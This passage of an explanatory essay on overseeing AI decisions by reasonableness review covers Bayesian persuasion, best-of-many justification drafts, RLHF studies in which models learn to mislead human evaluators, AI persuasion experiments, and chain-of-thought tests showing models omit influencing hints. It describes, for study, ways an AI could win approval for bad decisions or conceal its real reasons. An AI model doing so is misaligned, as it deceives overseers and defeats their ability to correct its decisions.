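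With the most detailed accounts, the five restaurant reviewers' false rejections ranged from about 30% to 96%, mostly because some reviewers reject more readily than others. But two reviewers with very different thresholds can still both fail to think of the ambulances. An overseer could test whether a reviewer shares a decision-maker's blind spots by using tasks with known answers to compare the share of planted errors it catches with the share of the decision-maker's own errors it catches. In the example above, the reviewer would catch 80% of randomly planted errors but only 48% of the other model's own errors.

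## Can a persuasive justification get a bad decision approved?

Overseers judge reasonableness partly by reading the justification, so an AI system that argues well for bad decisions might get them approved. Economists have shown that even a perfectly rational overseer can be persuaded in this way. In experiments with people, explanations sometimes help readers catch mistakes and sometimes only make them more trusting.

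### Persuading a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows the design.

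If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. With 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Innocent | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

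When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 600 people, although she knows that 700 of the defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The same reasoning works for any reviewer. Let *p* be the share of decisions that deserve approval, and let *t* be how probable it must be that a decision deserves approval before the reviewer approves it, with *p* lower than *t*. The persuader gets all the good decisions approved, then adds bad ones until the good ones make up only a share *t* of the approvals. If *A* is the share of all decisions approved, then *p*/*A* = *t*, so

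*A* = *p*/*t*

which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The share of approvals that are bad is 1 − *t*, or half. A reviewer who insisted on 90% would approve only a third of the decisions, and one in ten of those would be bad.

The evidence doesn't make the judge more accurate. She decides 700 of the 1,000 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Like the prosecutor, an AI system could persuade without lying. Suppose a system has picked Park and earns a reward if the city approves its choice of bridge. It could order a sonar scan that reports damage under every damaged bridge but also under many undamaged ones. If the scan reported damage under Park, every figure in the justification could be accurate even if the bridge were undamaged.

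### What the model assumes

The prosecutor must commit to an investigation and report whatever it finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) treats his gain from this commitment as obvious. If he could choose his claim after seeing the facts, he would always claim guilt. A judge who knew this would learn nothing from the claim and would acquit everyone, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) explains.

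A chatbot that can write a fluent case for any bridge is more like this second prosecutor. A rational reviewer would ignore how well it argues and rely on how often its choices are reasonable. Its arguments couldn't sway her, but she would no longer be judging each choice individually. If only 300 in 1,000 choices were reasonable, she would refuse them all. If 900 in 1,000 were, as in the earlier example, she would approve them all, including the 100 bad ones.

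The prosecutor must also know how much evidence the judge requires. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) notes that a persuader may lack this knowledge in almost every application. An AI system might learn it if its developers trained it on thousands of past approvals and refusals. The judge must know the odds and calculate without error, which real overseers don't do.

### The best of twenty drafts

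Exploiting an overseer's mistakes takes much less planning. Suppose an overseer is careful enough that a justification for a bad decision gets past her only 5% of the time. If the system writes 20 justifications and submits the one most likely to succeed, its chance of approval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 60 drafts it would be 95%.

These figures are close to a worst case. To reach them, the system needs a way to tell which draft would pass, such as testing drafts on a copy of an AI reviewer. The drafts must also pass or fail independently, which is unlikely when they all defend the same decision. Suppose instead that half of the bad decisions are so plainly bad that no draft would pass, and that drafts for the other half pass 10% of the time. A single draft still passes 5% of the time on average, but the best of 20 now passes 44% of the time.

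Selection also helps good decisions, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose 900 of 1,000 decisions are reasonable, and a single draft for a reasonable decision passes 90% of the time. With single drafts, the overseer approves 810 reasonable decisions and 5 bad ones. With the best of 20 independent drafts, she approves practically all 900 reasonable decisions and 64 bad ones. The bad share of approvals rises from 0.6% to 6.6%. She can see only that she is approving more decisions than before, and she may well conclude that the system has improved.

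An overseer who knew about the drafts could hold each justification to a higher standard or ask to see every draft. She is less likely to know about the selection if it happened during training.

### Training for approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this training could favour answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

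In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

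The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the story answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story, which was typically several thousand words long. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and they didn't know whether a model had produced an answer before or after the training.

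| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers' approval rate across all answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first setting, the readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

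The readers and students did make an effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained story model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and the trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow. One of its programs passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

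### What the model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (2026). During training, the program cut each story off after about 480 tokens (word fragments), although the stories averaged about 5,000. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable after the cut. The model being trained therefore mostly couldn't find the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer either.

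Researchers noticed the problem because the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't work out the answer can still learn to argue for whichever letter it has picked.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training for the general-preferences setting, one of the three. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time, training on approval raised the model's accuracy on the task from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

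They also cut the stories again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full text mattered. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return even with the text missing. This shows that the original result was fragile, and it weakens their claim that the missing text fully explains the pattern.

The programming study had milder versions of the same fault. Its program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll didn't repeat that training.

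The critics also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues told them that they had deliberately limited the information, because people with little time can't check long texts either. The original paper didn't explain this, and it presented the training as standard practice.

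The critique is convincing about ordinary training, where developers would normally let a model read the question it has to answer. But the faulty version resembles some kinds of oversight. A reward model that scores arguments without the story is like a city official who reads the system's page of reasons without opening the inspection files. If such officials supplied the training signal, the system would learn what sounds good to someone who hasn't read the files. Giving both sides the story fixed most of this for the story questions because the text contained each answer. The bridge files can rule out Park, but they don't settle the choice between Mill and Ferry, so a system could still gain by arguing better there.

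### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Overseers need to know whether reading an explanation makes them better or worse at judging. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested five ways of presenting AI answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each group had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

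| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Arguments that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy. By the sensitivity formula used earlier, d′ was about 0.57 with the full reasoning and 0.54 with arguments on both sides, compared with 0.16 with no explanation. These figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that showing arguments on both sides was the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearer difference between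 the two formats was that people who saw the full reasoning had a lower threshold for accepting any answer, right or wrong.

Even that difference is uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54% with no explanation and 47% with arguments on both sides comes to about seven judgments. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the experiment is only weak evidence about which format is safest.

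In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that AI explanations helped people a lot on one kind of task. They gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

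On visual puzzles where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern, explanations produced no clear gain over the answer alone. In another test with such puzzles, people saw the AI's answer first and then its explanation, which made them more confident but no more accurate. These experiments were small too, with 20 people in each group for the logic questions.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task. One likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check whether each step of the explanation follows. Someone who has never studied electromagnetism can't check a physics explanation that way, and a verbal account of a visual pattern may be harder to check than the pattern itself. If this is right, an explanation of the bridge decision would help most where it points to something in the file, such as the page with the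 latest measurement of the crack.

### Does a more forceful explanation persuade more?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. They asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

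The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Only the neutral explanation clearly increased agreement compared with showing the prediction alone. Agreement tapered off with the extremely persuasive version, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language suspicious. That version also slowed people down.

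An overseer who watches for pushy justifications may therefore be watching for the wrong thing. These predictions are also closer to real oversight than exam questions are, because a student's profile is never enough to tell whether they will pass. But Marusich and colleagues only asked the AI to defend predictions it had made, not to mislead anyone.

### When the AI tries to mislead

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 people. Some took the quiz, while others earned money by persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the persuader for other quiz takers. Each question had two options, and the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right one or the wrong one.

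| Persuader | Quiz takers chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Quiz takers chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer without any help, so these figures overstate how many people the persuaders misled, but the comparison between Claude and humans is still fair. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not.

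People might protect themselves by noticing that an adviser keeps being wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI, mostly GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to say false things. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

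When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, an adviser with a good record was more persuasive. On a question they were unsure about, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded them 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had made four false arguments in a row. When they never learned the right answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the adviser's record made almost no difference.

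In the third experiment, the researchers made persuasion harder by choosing, for the last discussion, a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who hadn't learned the right answers, 38% changed their minds when the adviser had always been right before, and 48% did when it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI stated an answer without arguing for it, the figures were 19% and 16%, so most of the persuasion came from the conversation.

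In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, even though 94% of the people it talked to could tell it was an AI. Participants trusted the AI at first and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes.

The first three experiments used American psychology students, and the AI models in these studies are well behind today's. The models were also told to persuade, so the results show how a model can affect people when instructed to, not how often it misleads an overseer unprompted. But Jones and colleagues found that feedback was what protected people, and overseers turn to reasonableness review when they can't get feedback soon enough, or at all.

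### Where more than one answer is acceptable

Every question in these experiments had a right answer, which makes some persuasion look worse than it would in a reasonableness review. If the system persuades an engineer who preferred Ferry to approve Mill, she hasn't made a mistake, because both are defensible. The persuasion causes a false acceptance only if she approves an indefensible option like Park.

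Arguing for Park should also be harder than arguing for a wrong quiz answer. Wen and colleagues used the most tempting wrong option for each story question, and Jones and colleagues chose questions that students got right only about half the time. An argument for Park has to misstate the city's file or leave most of it out. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often a careful reader would approve a decision as far outside the range as Park. They are a better guide to decisions just outside it, where a slightly slanted account of the evidence might be enough to win approval.

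In other ways, reasonableness review is more vulnerable to persuasive justifications than correctness review. An overseer who works out the answer first can compare the system's argument with it. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments were harder to persuade the more confident they had been beforehand. A reasonableness reviewer may have no answer of her own. She asks whether a competent person could defend the decision, and the system's justification looks like proof that someone could.

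A more deferential reviewer, who has a lower *t* in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, approves more bad decisions. When 30% of decisions are reasonable, lowering *t* from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the share approved from 60% to 75%, and three-fifths of those approvals are bad. If *t* falls to 0.3, the persuader gets everything approved without offering any evidence.

Most people in these studies were also not experts, and they had minutes where an engineer might have days. Wen and colleagues didn't test more skilled reviewers. In the restaurant experiment, detailed accounts mainly made AI reviewers reject more, so they may respond differently from people.

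A more direct test would start with decisions that experts had already rated, such as treatments that a panel of doctors had rated using the RAND/UCLA method. An AI system could write the best case it can for both the appropriate and the inappropriate treatments. Other doctors, who hadn't seen the ratings, would then approve or refuse each treatment, some with only the patient's file and some with the AI's justification as well. If the justifications raised approval of both kinds of treatment equally, they would be persuading doctors without helping them tell which treatments were appropriate. Results for treatments rated uncertain would need to be reported separately, because approving one of those isn't an error.

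## Are the stated reasons the real reasons?

A justification can be sound and still have played no part in the decision. Suppose a council official adds a note to the bridge files saying that she expects the answer to be Mill. The AI system picks Mill and explains that the bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day and is corroding. Both statements are true, and Mill is in the defensible range. But if the system would have picked whichever bridge the official named, the traffic and corrosion are a pretext, a reason that is acceptable in itself but is not why the system chose Mill.

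Approving Mill would not be a false acceptance, but the pretext does harm later. An overseer who believes the page of reasons will expect the system to favour busy, corroding bridges next year, but it will pick Park if the official names Park. The pretext also hides the factor that most needs review, because nobody will ask whether an official's note should count if they don't know that it did. The *Chenery* rule can't catch a pretext that was given at the time of the decision.

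### A question about citizenship

In March 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. Earlier censuses had often asked some people this question, but none since 1950 had asked every household. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding. States with many noncitizens could then lose federal money and seats in Congress.

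Ross said the Justice Department had asked for better data on citizens of voting age to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, he told Congress under oath that he had acted "solely" in response to that request.

Eighteen states sued, along with cities and campaign groups. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court began by applying the ordinary test from *State Farm*. The Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead of adding a question. Under that plan it would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the question were added. The Bureau was confident that it could estimate the 35 million accurately, but it had not yet built the model to do so. Five justices held that Ross's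 choice was reasonable and that he had reasonably explained it.

A different majority of five justices then held that his explanation "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only member of both majorities. Four of his colleagues would have let the decision stand, and the other four thought it was both unreasonable and pretextual. Only Roberts concluded that a reasonable decision with an adequate explanation could fail because the explanation wasn't genuine.

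### What exposed the pretext

Nobody could have discovered this from Ross's original memo. After the lawsuits began, the government handed over the documents he had considered, then added a second memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been thinking about the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that other documents must be missing, and the trial court ordered the government to complete the record, which added more than 12,000 pages, including internal emails. The court also let the challengers question some officials under oath, though the Supreme Court blocked them from questioning Ross.

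The new evidence showed how the request had come about:

1. Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office. Nothing suggested that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind.
2. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale".
3. The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither attempt succeeded.
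4. Commerce staff suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself.
5. The Justice Department's letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff. The department then declined to discuss with the Census Bureau other ways of getting the data.

Roberts objected because the evidence suggested that the only reason Ross gave had not led to the decision. He did not find any single step improper, and he accepted that officials arrive with policies in mind, look for support and often have political reasons they don't state.

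The Court did not forbid the question, so Ross could have tried again with a better explanation, but the forms had to go to the printer within days. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* reports that officials first said the census would go ahead without the question, while President Trump continued the dispute. The 2020 census did not include the question. Without the printing deadline, the case might have ended like *Chenery*, with the same decision and new reasons.

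### Should a reviewer look for motives?

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought the Court should have stopped once it found the stated reason adequate. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Courts normally presume that officials act honestly, and in his view the evidence proved at most that Ross had several reasons. A senior Justice Department lawyer had drafted the letter of request and five others had reviewed it. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing from the Census Bureau, which Thomas took as a sign that Ross was weighing the evidence.

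Thomas also worried that in later cases a suspicious judge could pin the facts to a corkboard and use string to make "an eye-catching conspiracy web". He thought opponents could attack almost any major decision this way. His example was a 2015 rule on internet providers, which critics said the regulator had adopted only because President Obama wanted it.

Thomas was right that people can start with a conclusion and then find a good reason for it. An engineer may suspect Ferry before she opens the inspection reports, and the reports may prove her right. But Ross's staff had looked for any department willing to make the request, including two offices with no role in enforcing the Voting Rights Act. The majority's account fits that search better than Thomas's, although he replied that the data might also have been useful for immigration policy.

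His objections apply only partly to AI. Courts presume that officials are honest partly out of respect for another branch of government, and nobody owes software that respect. Questioning an AI system also doesn't take a cabinet secretary away from other work. But an overseer who searches thousands of pages of logs for a hidden motive can still mistake coincidences for evidence of one. Unlike the Court, the overseer can remove the suspected motive and have the system decide again.

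### Testing a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. They call the reasoning "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with one change, such as a hint that points to a different answer.
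3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention these cues. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. After reinforcement learning led models to exploit the hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

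Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched | Hint acknowledged |
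|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data labels this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The council official's note is most like the professor's opinion, which the models left unacknowledged nearly half the time.

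These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main method used an AI model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and it put the rate for the professor's opinion at 53.9%. A second method, which first searched for telltale words, put it at 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without saying that the opinion mattered. For example, it might write that a professor favours B, say it will check independently, and then give reasons for choosing B. That mention may be enough for an overseer, because it shows which factor to remove before running the decision again.

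DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous and the model may have changed between the two tests. So the higher figure is not good evidence that models have become more candid. Young also ran each version of a question only once. A model may switch answers by chance when the wording changes, so the hint may not have caused the switch in some of the 10,276 cases.

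### Reading the notes as well as the answer

The models' reasoning still revealed far more than their final answers. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern. Across 10,506 cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time.

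Young goes too far in concluding that models "systematically suppress" what they have recognised. The models were asked to choose one option, not to explain what had influenced them, and a short answer leaves out most things. But an overseer who sees only the final page is still in the same position as someone who has read Ross's memo but not the emails. For the bridge decision, the city should ask for the system's working notes as well as its page of reasons.

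### Is leaving something out the same as hiding it?

No explanation can list everything that influenced a decision. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. In the three small models they tested, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant cases as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those cases, including one that replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have mattered, even though it had left out the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings they tried, and in 60% in one.

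They also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. When they sampled 16 responses to each question with the professor's opinion, one of Google's small models mentioned it at least once in close to 90% of cases. The other two models stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in the question's data or formatting.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If every response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

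1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%

An overseer usually reads one account of a decision, and that account could still leave out the professor 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. Roberts made a similar allowance for officials' unstated reasons. But even if all of the bridge system's remarks about traffic influenced its choice, the city would still want to know about the official's note. An omission matters to an overseer if they would have objected to the missing factor.

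Another test measures whether reasons help predict later decisions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows an observer a model's answer and reasoning for one case, then asks the observer to predict the model's answer to a similar case. Suppose observers who see only the answer predict 60% of the next answers correctly, and those who also read the reasoning predict 75%. Even an ideal observer would make some mistakes, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the ideal observer scored 90%, the reasoning would have provided half of the possible improvement. If the reasoning provided no improvement, reading this year's page of reasons would not help the city predict next year's choice.

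### Rerunning the bridge decision

The city could test the system that picked Mill in the same way. Suppose it runs the system 100 times with the official's note and 100 times without it, changing nothing else. The system picks Mill 90 times with the note and 45 times without. Leaving chance aside, the note accounts for at least 45 of the 90 choices of Mill. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 9 of those 90 runs, then in at least 36 runs the note caused the choice and the reasoning left it out.

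The city should also change the facts the system gave as reasons. It could cut Mill's traffic in the file from 40,000 vehicles a day to 4,000. If the system still picks Mill and now writes mainly about corrosion, the traffic was not needed for the choice, even though the system first gave it as a reason.

A factor can matter without showing up in a test like this. Suppose the note and the traffic figure would each have been enough to make the system pick Mill. Removing either one then changes nothing, and the city could wrongly conclude that neither had any influence. The city would have to remove both at once to see their effect. Testing every combination of ten factors would take 1,024 versions of the file, so the city would have to choose which combinations to test.

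The city must also think of the right factor to test. In the experiments, researchers knew where to look because they had planted the hint themselves. The city may not know that the official attached a note, or it may suspect the note when the order of the files influenced the system. The challengers in the census case had the same difficulty until they got the missing documents. A complete record of what the system received, including cover notes and earlier messages, would give the city a list of factors to test. The city could also use a log to check whether the system settled on Mill before it opened the inspection reports, much as the emails showed that Ross had wanted the question before anyone asked for it.

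### Are AI systems easier to inspect than officials?

Caputo argues that even sincere officials' reasoning is hard to inspect, because psychologists have found that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgments. A written record lets others hold experts accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they actually did.

He accepts that AI systems have a similar fault. For example, a system that refuses a benefit claim may cite factors that did not decide the case. He recommends checking the cited evidence against the record and testing the claimed factors on similar cases. He also hopes researchers will learn to examine a model's internal states well enough to detect signs of pretext, or to confirm that it considered an objection from the public.

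Zaman and Srivastava took a small step in that direction. They used a technique called the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, to trace hints that the written reasoning never mentioned. But a hint might be present in a model's internal states without affecting its choice, just as an engineer could read the official's note and ignore it. The researchers used a separate causal analysis to test for an effect, and found that unmentioned hints could change answers partly by changing the reasoning itself. Caputo calls the field young, and overseers can't yet count on such methods for a decision as complicated as choosing a bridge.

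Written reasoning is easier to use, but researchers have found that training a model on how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative. Zaman and Srivastava warn that even well-meant training to mention hints could have this effect. Models would learn to mention hints without necessarily learning to report what influenced them.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites some encouraging research showing that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning when told to restrict it, and that overseers can monitor frontier models fairly well across a wide range of tasks. But it also cites decision tasks in which models had biases that their reasoning never mentioned. Finding the official's note in the reasoning is useful, but if it isn't there, the overseer still has to run the decision again without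 the note.

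## What does reviewing one decision at a time miss?

Rerunning a decision can expose an influence strong enough to change it, but a weaker influence may change the outcome in only some close cases. Reasonableness review leaves the choice between defensible options to the decision-maker, so an AI system can favour the same side for years without making any decision that an overseer should refuse.

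### A lean that no single case shows

A city repairs too few bridges to reveal such a pattern. Suppose it also uses an AI system to settle deposit disputes between landlords and tenants. In 1,000 of these disputes, the evidence is balanced enough that a decision for either side would be defensible, and the system decides for the landlord in 560. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 files will correctly approve every decision.

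If each side were equally likely to win, landlords would win about 500, give or take some luck. The standard deviation measures how much luck to expect:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16

where *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the share that landlords should win. The excess of 60 is 3.8 standard deviations. Luck alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about once in 6,000 such runs.

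The overseer needs many cases to detect a lean toward one side. If landlords won 56 of 100 disputes, their share would be only 1.2 standard deviations above an even split, which could easily happen by chance. In a million disputes, even a 50.2% share would be 4 standard deviations above an even split, although a lean that small might not be worth correcting.

The overseer also has to separate the balanced disputes from the rest. Suppose the city mixes the balanced disputes with 4,000 clear ones that split evenly. Landlords then win 2,560 of 5,000, which is only 1.7 standard deviations above half, so the lean toward landlords is easy to miss.

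### Which split would be fair?

The calculation shows that 560 wins are hard to explain if the fair split is even, but it may not be even. Landlords might tend to have slightly stronger evidence in close disputes, perhaps because they keep better paperwork. In that case, 560 wins could be normal, or could even reflect a lean towards tenants.

| Fair share for landlords | Expected wins | How far 560 is from that |
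|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 3.8 standard deviations above |
| 55% | 550 | 0.6 above |
| 60% | 600 | 2.6 below |

To choose between these baselines, the overseer has to know how strong each side's evidence usually is, but reasonableness review was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The city could ask experienced adjudicators to decide a sample of the disputes, but they may also favor one side.

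Researchers can detect some biases by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's name, even if they don't know what split of decisions would be fair. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving models identical résumés under men's and women's names. Some models were up to three times more likely to hire the woman, yet models recommended paying women less.

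The city could also change a landlord from a company to a private owner without changing the facts. But it couldn't swap the landlord and the tenant, because they make different kinds of claims. If the system always trusted a written inventory over a tenant's photographs, landlords would benefit, and the city would never discover this by changing names.

### One model in place of many officials

Human adjudicators have leans too, as the gaps between US immigration judges suggest, but when many people decide, their leans partly cancel. Suppose 100 adjudicators each decide 1,000 balanced disputes, and their leans are scattered around an even split, typically by six percentage points in either direction. Their combined lean will typically be about 0.6 points, which shifts about 600 of the 100,000 disputes. A single model with a six-point lean would shift about 6,000 if it decided them all.

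The cancelling is incomplete if the adjudicators share a prejudice, and it doesn't help a tenant whose case went to a harsh adjudicator. With a single model, a tenant's result at least doesn't depend on which adjudicator gets the case.

Using several models would help only if their biases differed. The bias towards companies and the authorities described earlier appeared in the combined answers of 26 models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions, although other research suggests that which gender models prefer may depend on how the task is framed.

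*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

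The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms shared one model, 75% would get none.

### Is it wrong to reject the same people everywhere?

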